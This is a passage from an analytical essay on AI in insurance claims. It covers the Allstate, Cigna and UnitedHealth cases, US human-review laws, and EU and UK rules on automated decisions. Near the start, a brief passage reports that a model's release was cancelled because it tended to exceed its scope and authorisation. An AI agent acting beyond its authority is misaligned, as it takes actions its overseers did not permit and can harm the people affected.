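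Limiting autonomy to low-value cases doesn't fully solve this. Zhang, Esposito and Yang model a client who permits AI on a legal matter when the expected benefit exceeds a risk that grows with the matter's value. This rule makes sense for a company choosing how its own lawyers work, because the company bears the risk. In a claim, the insurer permits the AI but the claimant bears much of the risk, and $800 may matter more to her than $80,000 does to the insurer.

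The system in *Governing the Edge* builds compliance into the workflow instead of relying on a person to approve each result. That can work well for rules a programmer can write down, such as never paying more than the policy limit, but nobody can write a rule that determines whether a collision caused a particular person's neck pain. If an AI agent gets that wrong, the insurer is still responsible but may have no employee who can explain the judgement to Keller.

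Agents can also exceed their authority. *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation. OpenAI had cancelled the model's release. An agent with that tendency can do limited harm if it can only save drafts, but it should not have credentials for email or payments.

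Insurers that want to give the agent more autonomy could start with actions that are unlikely to hurt the claimant, such as requesting a missing invoice from a garage or paying an undisputed bill up to an enforced limit. A person should still decide refusals, reductions and settlement offers until insurers can show how often the agent would have underpaid, based on independent checks of real claims.

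## Insurance claims: when recommendations worked as decisions

Requiring a person to decide refusals and offers protects Keller only if that person does more than confirm the software's output. Critics have accused three large American insurers of treating the output as the decision: Allstate when valuing injuries, Cigna when refusing medical bills and UnitedHealth when ending nursing care. At all three, employees formally made the decisions. Regulators examined Allstate and published their findings. The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth have not reached trial, so most of the public claims about their software are still allegations.

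### Colossus and the Allstate settlement

Colossus values injuries with fixed rules. It is far simpler than a language model, but it does the same job as AI that suggests a settlement range. Allstate introduced it in 1995 and 1996. In 2009 regulators from Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York began examining how Allstate used it, and the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) includes the resulting agreement.

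An adjuster enters the injury, treatment and prognosis into Colossus, which uses about 600 injury profiles and 10,000 rules to assign the injury severity points. A curve then converts the points into a dollar range for general damages, meaning compensation for pain and other harm that has no bill. The adjuster enters the medical bills, lost wages and any shared blame by hand, and the program adjusts its total to account for them. If Colossus valued Keller's pain at $6,000 to $9,000, the recommendation would be $23,300 to $26,300 with her $17,300 in bills and lost wages included.

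At Allstate, that figure was not the final value. An experienced employee called an evaluation consultant discussed the claim with the adjuster and set a range, and the adjuster negotiated within it unless new information came in. Allstate settled over 90% of its Colossus claims within this range, but because the consultant set the range, the percentage doesn't measure agreement with the software. The regulators found no evidence of a rule that tied settlements to Colossus's value, but they did not publish how often the consultants adopted that value.

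The software's influence is easier to see in tuning, the industry's term for keeping the curve up to date. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate matched recent settlements to severity points in each of 119 regions. This could correct a low recommendation only to the extent that people had departed from it. Suppose an injury deserves $10,000 for pain but Colossus recommends $8,000. If every claim settles at $8,000, tuning leaves the recommendation unchanged. If a third of the claimants hold out for $10,000, the average settlement is about $8,670, and tuning to that average would still leave the next claimants $1,330 short if they accept the recommendation.

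Tuning also depends on which settlements the insurer enters. In an account published by CLM, an association for claims professionals, the New York insurance official Steven Nachman said that Allstate's regional managers had too much discretion. Some entered unnecessary data and left out important data such as jury verdicts. Verdicts are among the few values in the system that the insurer did not choose, so leaving them out removes a useful check. The agreement records no evidence of impropriety in any particular tuning, which suggests that the regulators saw poor control rather than deliberate manipulation.

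The regulators' examiner spent more than 8,500 hours looking for a wider pattern of low payments in over a million pages of documents and data from nearly two million injury claims. The regulators identified no "institutional issues involving underpayment". But they decided not to review individual claim files, so they made no finding about whether any particular person received too little. Settlement data can show that similar claims got different amounts in two regions, but someone would have to read the files to find out whether Allstate undervalued an injury everywhere.

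Allstate agreed to pay $10 million and admitted no wrongdoing. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the money would go to 45 states. Of this, $200,000 covered the four lead regulators' expenses, and the rest was mainly for training examiners to monitor claims software. None of the money was compensation for claimants.

The conditions, which ran until the end of 2015, were more useful. Allstate had to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. It could not require staff to settle "based solely on" the software's value, or reward them for settling above or below it. The ban on rewards addresses a problem that a rule about who decides would not, because an adjuster who earns a bonus for settling below the software's figure has a reason to pay less, even with full authority to pay more. The regulators did not find that Allstate had paid such bonuses.

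The tuning standard was weaker. According to CLM, the goal was a payment rate as close to 1.00 as possible, with no more than half of closed claims paid above the recommendation. The payment rate appears to compare what Allstate paid with what Colossus recommended. If so, a rate of 1.00 shows only that the two agree, which they could do even if both were too low. The required audit also excluded claims in which the payment did not exceed special damages, such as bills and lost wages, so the test of whether the software valued pain correctly left out people who received nothing for it.

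### PxDx and refusals signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for procedure and diagnosis, picks out medical bills in which the two do not match under the insurer's rules. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusals. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* cites a 2023 ProPublica report alleging that Cigna used the tool to refuse thousands of claims, at times in seconds. The patients' complaint against Cigna alleges that the doctors refused claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

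At that rate, a doctor could sign 3,600 refusals in an hour. Spending two minutes on each patient's record would take 120 hours. If the allegation is true, signing in batches made the software's output decisive, because the doctor could remove any claim from the batch but had no way of knowing which one to remove.

Cigna could reasonably argue that some refusals need very little medical judgement. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor who reads the whole record may reach the same answer. But that depends on the bill listing every relevant condition. If a clinic's billing office left one out, the doctor would find it in the record.

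The case is three years old but still at an early stage. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members. This is the number of people they want to represent, not the number of wrong refusals.

### nH Predict and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, a tool used for patients who go to a nursing facility after hospital. These patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide public health cover for older Americans. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need.

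Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The newsletter reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover his care after the refusal. It denies nearly all the allegations about how it came to refuse.

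UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The plaintiffs say the nH Predict software made them instead. The magistrate judge notes in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) that UnitedHealth calls this a "faulty premise", and leaves the question for later, so the court has not found that the software decided anyone's coverage.

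The most important allegation about incentives is that naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered attributes this to the company's internal documents. For a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. A care coordinator with that target could hardly act on a doctor's advice that a patient needed another week, even with the formal authority to do so. If the newsletter's reading of the documents is right, this would be a much clearer failure than automation bias, because staff would have risked discipline for using their own judgement.

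A trial could test this. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. It must also produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, and on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The plaintiffs probably need those less than the employee records, because the code could show how the tool predicted 20 days but not what happened to an employee who allowed 27.

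UnitedHealth had asked the court to begin with a narrower question, whether it used nH Predict "in place of" medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused to split the case. An insurer could answer the narrower question by showing that a doctor signed every refusal, but the plaintiffs need evidence about targets, training and time to find out whose judgement decided the result.

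The "90% error rate" often quoted against nH Predict covers only the refusals that patients appealed. The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the true error rate lower than 90%, but the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal.

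High reversal rates are also common outside naviHealth. Federal investigators found that insurers reversed about 95% of the nursing-stay refusals that patients appealed, compared with 97% for requests that naviHealth handled. The small difference suggests a general problem with how these plans refuse nursing care, and is weak evidence that this software made it worse. Across all kinds of care, Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, and patients appealed only about 12% of those refusals, leaving roughly 2.8 million unchallenged.

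The second statistic, from a Senate investigation cited by the court, is that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is suspicious, but the company changed its contractor and its software together, so the figure doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. It also doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong.

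As of September 2026, the court had not approved a class. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to request one, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The surviving claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its plan documents. In *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid premiums for a review process they did not get. On that theory, members who paid for a doctor's decision and received a signed prediction might have lost something even if the refusal was medically correct.

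### Paying automatically but never refusing automatically

One response to such cases is a rule that software may approve and pay a claim by itself, but only a person may refuse one. The main argument for this rule is that the insurer then bears the mistakes software makes by itself, and it can afford and detect them more easily than a claimant can. An insurer that pays a false $300 claim has the records to discover why, whereas a claimant wrongly refused $300 may need the money for rent and has no access to those records.

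The rule can also save the insurer money. Suppose software pays 10,000 small claims and 2% of the payments are mistakes of $300 each, for a loss of $60,000. If each claim would have taken a handler 15 minutes at $40 an hour, the insurer saves $100,000 in wages. Losses could exceed the savings if dishonest customers learn what the software will pay. An insurer therefore needs to keep checking a sample of payments, and policyholders will bear some of the losses if it does not.

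Allianz says that in its German pet insurance business, people handle the claims the software is uncertain about. This arrangement can leave some refusals without human review, because software can be very confident that a claim should fail. An insurer that wants the asymmetric rule has to send every proposed refusal to a person, whatever the software's confidence score.

Partial payment is the most obvious gap in a rule that a person must make every refusal. If a family claims $9,000 for a flooded kitchen and the software pays $6,500 within a minute, the insurer records an automatic payment, but nobody has decided to refuse the other $2,500. The family may also be less likely to argue once it has been paid. The insurer could close this gap by treating any payment below the amount claimed as a refusal of the rest, which would require a person's decision.

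That rule works for a kitchen with a builder's invoice but is harder to apply to a claim for pain. Keller's lawyers asked for $60,000, and almost every injury claim settles below the first demand. If any lower figure counts as a reduction, a person has to decide nearly every injury claim, which is probably right. If only a cut from the claim's "true" value counts, the insurer can avoid the rule by valuing the claim low at the start.

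An automatic payment may also be temporary, because health insurers sometimes pay a doctor's bill and later reclaim part of it as an overpayment. According to Indiana House Republicans' *Governor ceremonially signs Rep. McGuire's legislation to help Hoosiers with medical debt*, a new state law shortens the time insurers have to do this from two years to 180 days. A company that pays automatically and then uses software to reclaim the money has only delayed the refusal, so the asymmetric rule should also require a person to approve any demand for repayment.

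Delay can cause claimants as much trouble as refusal, especially those whose claims the software doesn't pay. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 claims for minor water damage are valid, and the software correctly pays 700 of them at once. Handlers then receive the other 300, of which 250 are valid and 50 are invalid. Invalid claims make up 5% of all claims but 17% of those that handlers see, so handlers may become more suspicious of everyone whose claim reaches them, although five out of six are entitled to payment.

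Staff cuts can lengthen the wait for people whose claims the software does not pay. If 1,000 claims used to take an average of 30 minutes each, the office needed 500 hours. When the software pays 700 of them, the remaining 300 are the difficult ones and might take an hour each. If a manager then cuts staff by 70% because the software handles 70% of claims, the office has 150 hours for 300 hours of work. The insurer can truthfully advertise that most customers get paid instantly while the queue grows every month. It should publish the waiting time for claims that the software did not pay, because the average for all claims would hide the delay.

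### What American laws require of the person

Several states now restrict the use of AI in refusing health claims, but their requirements for the reviewer differ widely. To compare them, the last column of the table shows whether a reviewer who spent one second on each claim, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, could plausibly meet the requirement.

| Measure | What the person must do | Enough in one second? |
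|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed doctor or other qualified professional decides what is medically necessary, considering the patient's own history | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A licensed medical director personally reviews and signs each refusal | Doubtful |
| Indiana, HEA 1271 | Someone reviews the medical record before the insurer relies on software to lower a billing code | No |
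| Iowa, HF 2635, in the wording of a House amendment | AI must not be the "sole basis" for refusing, delaying or downgrading a request for care | Possibly |
| Florida, HB 527, which did not become law | A qualified person analyses the claim independently of the AI and checks the AI's output | No |

California's law has applied since January 2025. Arizona's took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *Navigating AI and Claim Handling in 2026* (Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin, 2026), written for Enlyte, a company that sells claims services. The signature that Arizona's law requires makes a named doctor accountable. But the doctors accused in the Cigna case also signed their refusals, so the protection depends on how strictly Arizona enforces the requirement to "review".

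Indiana's law targets downcoding, in which an insurer replaces the code on a doctor's bill with one that pays less. This is another form of the partial payment problem, and the law is a sensible response. Physicians Practice's *AI is cutting your claims. A new Indiana law fights back* (2026) describes the required check as a review of the patient's medical record, while the Indiana House Republicans' summary mentions only "human review". The difference could be large in practice, because a person who reviews a billing code without opening the record has only the software's reason to go on.

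Iowa's governor signed House File 2635 on 13 May, as Sommers (2026) reports in *Ban on some insurance prior authorizations expected to cut red tape*. The law concerns prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. The House amendment, Iowa Legislature's *H-8080* (2026), let AI do the first review but not be the sole basis for a decision to "deny, delay, or downgrade" on grounds of medical necessity. InsuranceNewsNet's *Health insurance legislation signed into law by Iowa Gov. Kim Reynolds* describes the final law more strongly, as a ban on using AI to decide whether to deny a request.

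Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026) deals with delay better than a simple ban on automatic refusals would, because it defines a downgrade to include changing an urgent request into a standard one. A label that moves a patient to a slower queue can therefore count as an adverse decision in itself. If the same rule applied to motor insurance, a person would have to confirm the "complex injury" label before it added seven weeks to Keller's wait.

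A law that bars insurers from refusing a claim on the "sole basis" of software output is easy to satisfy, because an insurer can add almost anything to that output. If a reviewer glances at the diagnosis and agrees with the recommended refusal, the insurer can argue that the refusal had two bases. Such a law rules out refusals that no person sees, and it lets insurers keep using tools that help staff find evidence. But it sets no minimum for how much the reviewer must know or how much weight their view must carry.

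Florida's failed bill came much closer to requiring independent judgement. Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), a staff analysis of the version before a committee in February, says the reviewer would have had to analyse the claim independently of the AI, check the accuracy of the AI's output, and determine that the claim was not payable or that the payment should be lower. The bill allowed AI to recommend a refusal, so an insurer could still have shown the reviewer that recommendation first, though a careful insurer would have hidden it until the reviewer had recorded a view.

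The bill would also have made it easier to catch people signing refusals in batches, by requiring insurers to record who refused each claim, the date and time, and the basis for the refusal, including anything the AI provided. An examiner could then have sorted the refusals by time and found 3,600 in an hour. Each refusal letter would have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision, but that would have told the claimant very little.

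Its penalties might not have discouraged a large company. For workers' compensation insurers, which cover injuries at work, fines were capped at $10,000 for all non-wilful violations arising from the same action, and at $100,000 for wilful ones. If a regulator treated a batch of 1,000 refusals as one action, the fine would have been at most $10 a claim, or $100 a claim if the violations were wilful.

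None of the requirements in the table deals with the kind of target that naviHealth allegedly set. A doctor could comply with most of them by spending ten minutes on a patient's record and signing a refusal, while knowing that approving another week of care would mean missing the target. Allstate's 2010 agreement was better in this respect because it prohibited rewards tied to the software's figure. A state that wants independent judgement should prohibit insurers from rewarding or penalising staff based on whether they agree with the software, and give examiners access to staff evaluations.

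Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) sets requirements from January 2027 for AI that insurers use to review whether care should be covered. But the federal government has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with its policy, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026). Insurers that build separate review procedures for each state may have to change them again if some of these laws don't last.

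### Property and motor claims

The four state bills in the table that became law don't help Keller, whose dispute is with a motor insurer. Florida's bill would have covered most kinds of insurance, including property and motor. Florida Senate's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025), the legislature's official record, shows that the House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026. It died in the Senate's Rules Committee on 13 March, and a similar Senate bill died in another committee the same day.

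Health insurance may have moved first because it has an obvious reviewer. A state can require a doctor to decide whether a patient needs more time in a nursing facility, but there is no equivalent professional licence for deciding what neck pain is worth. Florida would have accepted anyone with authority under its insurance law to adjust or refuse a claim, including ordinary adjusters. That seems reasonable, but the quality of the review would have depended on the training and workload their employers gave them.

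For property and motor insurance, most guidance is about how insurers manage their AI. NAIC, the state regulators' association, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023. Davis and Kennedy-Benjamin say more than 24 states have taken it up. Insurers need a written programme for responsible AI use, with risk management and internal audits. They should test for errors and bias, and they remain fully accountable for tools they buy from vendors. AI-supported decisions must also comply with existing laws on unfair trade practices and discrimination.

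This approach can find problems that no individual reviewer would see. If software suggests 10% less for the same injury in one region than in another, a handler who works in only one of them can't compare the two, but a company-wide test could. The bulletin's weakness is that an insurer can have a good written programme while nobody reads Keller's file properly. A state could require both company-wide tests and independent review of refusals and low offers.

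Ordinary claims law can protect a claimant better than AI rules do. Minnesota requires an independent evaluation before an insurer refuses certain liability claims, whether software or a junior employee wrote the first draft. The requirement also applies without anyone having to settle whether a program like Colossus, which uses fixed rules, counts as AI.

The gap in specific rules matters because the technology is already common. The Florida staff analysis cites NAIC surveys in which 88% of 193 motor insurers and 70% of 194 home insurers were using AI or planned to. The figures come from an NAIC page dated January 2025, so current use is probably higher. They count insurers that only plan to use AI together with those that use it every day, and they cover the whole business, including marketing. In claims, the insurers reported using AI to analyse pictures of accidents, detect fraud and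 estimate settlement values, as Colossus did at Allstate.

Even under Florida's bill, Keller could have received a refusal without the reviewer's contact details or any statement about AI, although she was the one who needed to challenge it. The bill would have required those disclosures only in refusal letters to policyholders, and the policyholder in her claim is Pope.

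## European law: when preparation counts as a decision

Keller would have stronger rights if Pope had hit her car in Munich. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, protects anyone whose data an organisation processes, so it wouldn't matter that the policy is Pope's. It covers decisions about individual people, whether the software behind them is a language model or a set of fixed rules. The EU's AI Act instead regulates AI products according to what their makers intend them for, and most of its duties apply only to products it classes as high-risk. The two laws differ on when preparing counts as deciding.

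### A score that was also a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

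The word "solely" seems to let an insurer say that a person made the decision, even if a handler clicks "approve" on every refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored them. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it only supplied information to the banks, which made the decisions.

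The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with the person. Banks were formally free to lend to someone with a poor score, but the Court looked at how much influence the score had in practice. According to the referring German court, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's step counted. SCHUFA would owe them no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank usually couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

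A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court said that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to weigh that claim against the person's right to know.

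### Applying the judgment to a claim score

Suppose a company sells insurers a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that a collision caused an injury. Keller's claim scores 31. Handlers are free to pay any claim, but they refuse 97 of every 100 that score below 40. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score is probably the decision, even though a handler signs each refusal. Who is responsible for that decision depends on the arrangement. SCHUFA ran its own database and sold scores to many banks, but if a vendor only runs software on an insurer's instructions, the insurer would normally be responsible.

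The judgment sets no acceptance rate at which relying on a score becomes drawing strongly on it, and such a rate would be a poor test. Staff in the imaginary Leeds and York offices both accepted 99% of the software's outputs, but York's staff left most of the files unread, and only York seems to draw strongly on the software. An insurer that wants to prove it is like Leeds would need records of how long handlers had the evidence open and what they thought the claim was worth before they saw the score.

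When the software suggests an offer instead of a refusal, insurers can reasonably object that the offer may have no legal effect on Keller, because she can turn down €24,000 and sue. But an offer of €15,000 for an injury worth €24,000 is also a refusal of the other €9,000. Someone who has been off work for months may not be able to wait for a trial, so the low offer probably affects her significantly. SCHUFA doesn't settle this, because it concerned people who could not get a loan at all.

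If Article 22 does apply, the exceptions are little help to Pope's insurer. Keller has no contract with it. The insurer could argue that a settlement is a contract the two sides are about to make, but a handler could make the same offer, so it is hard to call the automation necessary. Keller's medical records are a bigger obstacle. The GDPR lets an insurer use health data to deal with a legal claim, but a solely automated decision based on that data needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

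Germany has such a law for insurance. Its Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers make automated decisions under an insurance contract, including ones based on health data, if the decision gives the person what they asked for. A second exception covers binding fee rules for medical treatment. The first exception is close to the rule that software may pay a claim but never refuse one, and it handles partial payment correctly, because an automatic offer of €24,000 on a demand for €60,000 would not qualify.

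In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to allow automation as "necessary" for a contract even where a person could make the decision. This would remove the best argument against automatic offers to policyholders, but the change seems unlikely to survive. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists amendments on pseudonymous data, research and breach notices, but none on automated decisions. Negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position,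 according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until negotiations finish.

### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new version, which took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of personal aspects such as health, reliability or behaviour.

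For claims handling this is a better test than the word "solely", because a click by someone who hasn't read the file is hard to call meaningful. The York handlers would probably fail it. The test may be narrower than SCHUFA in one respect, since it concerns the person taking the final decision and doesn't expressly treat another company's score as a decision in itself. British courts can consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it.

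Under the same Act, a British company can now automate most significant decisions, provided it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the result and get a human to intervene. The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, which includes health data. An insurer could therefore automate decisions about a dented bumper much more freely than decisions about Keller's neck.

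### Four kinds of exempt task

Annex III, the AI Act's high-risk list, covers specific uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, essential services and justice. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the resulting duties. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether it complies and register it in an EU database. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as telling people about the AI and assigning competent staff to oversee it.

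Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it is intended for one of four kinds of task. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains each of them with examples:

| Exempt task | An example that qualifies | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
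| Improving work that a person has completed | Polishing the style of a judge's draft | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

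A system needs to fit only one row. All four assume that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, meaning that it does not affect the decision's substance. The European Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and in light of that condition, because they remove protections for people's rights.

Extraction and classification, two of the three jobs of bounded-scope AI, fit the exemptions closely. The Act's examples of a narrow procedural task include turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories. Suggestion does not fit, because under the Commission's draft a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case plays a decisive role and so is not preparatory. The Commission draws the line between organising the evidence and suggesting what to do with it, one step earlier than vendors, who usually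 draw it between suggesting and deciding. The Commission's line is better if people accept suggestions as readily as the experiments on automation bias indicate.

The draft is less clear about summaries. An AI system that summarises published judgments in a public database performs only narrow procedural tasks. But the Commission says its conclusion could be different if the software summarises a court hearing or selects the key arguments from it. The distinction makes sense, because a bad summary of a published judgment affects no particular person, while a summary of Keller's records that leaves out the January note can lower her compensation. A provider of a tool that summarises case files would be unwise to assume that the tool is exempt.

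A listed system that profiles people can never use the exemption, even if its task is narrow. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling, but predicting or judging something about them does. A tool could therefore check whether an applicant's form is complete and keep the exemption, but it would lose it by rating how honest the applicant seems. The Commission's draft also applies this to staff. If a tool looks for unusual hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles the recruiters and loses the exemption.

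### Reviewers, joined modules and advertising

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, a provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve every output. A system's intended purpose determines its class, and a reviewer does not change that purpose. The degree of human involvement can still help to show that a task really is procedural or preparatory. For high-risk systems, human oversight is one of the duties. This addresses part of Green's complaint that a reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable.

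Under paragraphs 75 and 76, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, even if some of them would be exempt alone. One example is a tool for judges with many similar cases. The first part extracts the facts of each claim, the second finds earlier decisions and the third suggests text for the judgment. The first part could be exempt if a court used it by itself, but it is high-risk as part of the whole. The same principle covers agents that work together. A component avoids this treatment only if it is genuinely separable and does not produce outputs that materially influence the case.

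This is stricter than the permission settings in most case platforms, which control each module separately. It also helps explain a problem that Parisel's map of connected agents was meant to find, in which a harmless-looking label determines what another module does. A vendor that sells extraction, summaries and recommendations as one package will find it hard to claim that the extraction is only preparation.

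A vendor's advertising can also help make its system high-risk, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales materials. The European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. For example, if a vendor's contract forbids insurers from using its general assistant to assess life insurance applicants, but its sales video shows an underwriter doing so, the product is probably high-risk. Vendors that describe one product as both preparing files for review and making better decisions will have to word their marketing more carefully.

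A buyer can also change the classification. If an insurer takes a general chatbot that is not high-risk and uses it to price individual health policies, the insurer can become the provider, with all the provider's legal duties. Data Protection Report warns that the same can happen when a company builds an agent for a high-risk purpose. An insurance manager could make such a change in an afternoon without realising that the company had taken on duties meant for software developers.

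The weakest part of these rules is that providers decide for themselves whether their AI systems are exempt. They benefit from the exemption, and their decision stands unless an authority reviews it and disagrees. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasons and register the system, and buyers can look up the registration. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, which will deter some providers.

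The guidelines are also not binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The May text is a consultation draft, so its examples could still change. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised the final version by the end of 2026.

### What the high-risk list leaves out

These refinements matter only for systems on the list, and most claims software is not on it. The insurance entry, point 5(c), covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission states that this excludes motor and home insurance. It also excludes claims management for health insurance, including systems that check whether a claim is valid or work out how much to pay. The Commission accepts that these systems might affect a person's enjoyment of their insurance but considers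 their function distinct from assessing risk or setting prices.

A private European health insurer could therefore apparently use a tool like nH Predict to decide how long to pay for nursing care without the tool being high-risk under this entry, because point 5(c) mentions only risk assessment and pricing. (If a public authority had outsourced the work, a separate entry on essential public benefits might apply.) This is a fair reading of the Act's words, but the result is hard to defend as a judgement about harm. An applicant who gets an unfair price from one life insurer can try another, but a patient whose insurer wrongly stops paying for care can't take that claim elsewhere.

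The justice entry, point 8(a), has a similar gap. It covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Tools for the parties and their lawyers are outside it, including those that help lawyers submit documents to a court. The AI tools that draft Keller's complaint and Pope's defence are not high-risk.

Whether an expert's AI is on the list can depend on who hired the expert. If the court appoints a doctor to report on Keller's neck, and the doctor uses AI to analyse her records, the doctor may be acting on the court's behalf, which would bring the AI within the entry. If Pope's insurer hires the same doctor to use the same software, the AI is outside the entry, although an error in either report could cost Keller the same amount. The draft treats the two cases differently because a court's expert works within the court's mandate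 and procedural control, while a party's expert takes instructions from that party.

For software that courts themselves use, the draft separates clerical help from legal judgement in some detail:

| What the court's software does | Class under the draft |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a hearing | Not on the list |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialisation | Not on the list |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Not on the list |
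| Labels a new claim "contract" or "inheritance" | On the list but exempt |
| Labels the claim and recommends whether it is admissible | High-risk |
| Suggests how earlier cases apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Drafts a decision in a small claim | High-risk |

The assistant in the Los Angeles debt cases suggested whether each legal requirement was met. It would almost certainly be high-risk if a European court used it. Docketing software that only checks whether a filing is complete would probably not be high-risk, because the draft allows for purely technical checks.

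The same rules extend to bodies that resolve disputes outside court, such as arbitrators and ombudsmen, if the outcome has legal effects. An outcome that binds only one side is enough. If an insurance ombudsman can bind insurers but not customers, an AI that helps the ombudsman apply the law to a complaint is high-risk. A 2025 amendment to the EU's consumer dispute rules also requires these bodies to tell the parties when automated means influence a decision, and gives them the right to request human review. That right applies even if the software isn't AI.

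A tool that suggests to a judge or ombudsman what Keller's injury is worth would be high-risk, but one that suggests a figure to the insurer is not. This is odd, because many more claims end with an insurer's offer than with a judgment. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. Claims decisions in health insurance would be a good first addition.

Other rules cover systems outside the high-risk class. A voice agent that takes Pope's first call must make clear that he is talking to a machine. In August 2025 EIOPA, the European insurance authority, published an opinion on how existing insurance law applies to AI that the Act does not class as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to manage fairness, data quality, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk. Supervisors can use the opinion when they examine a motor insurer, but it doesn't give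 Keller a right she can enforce.

### When the rules apply

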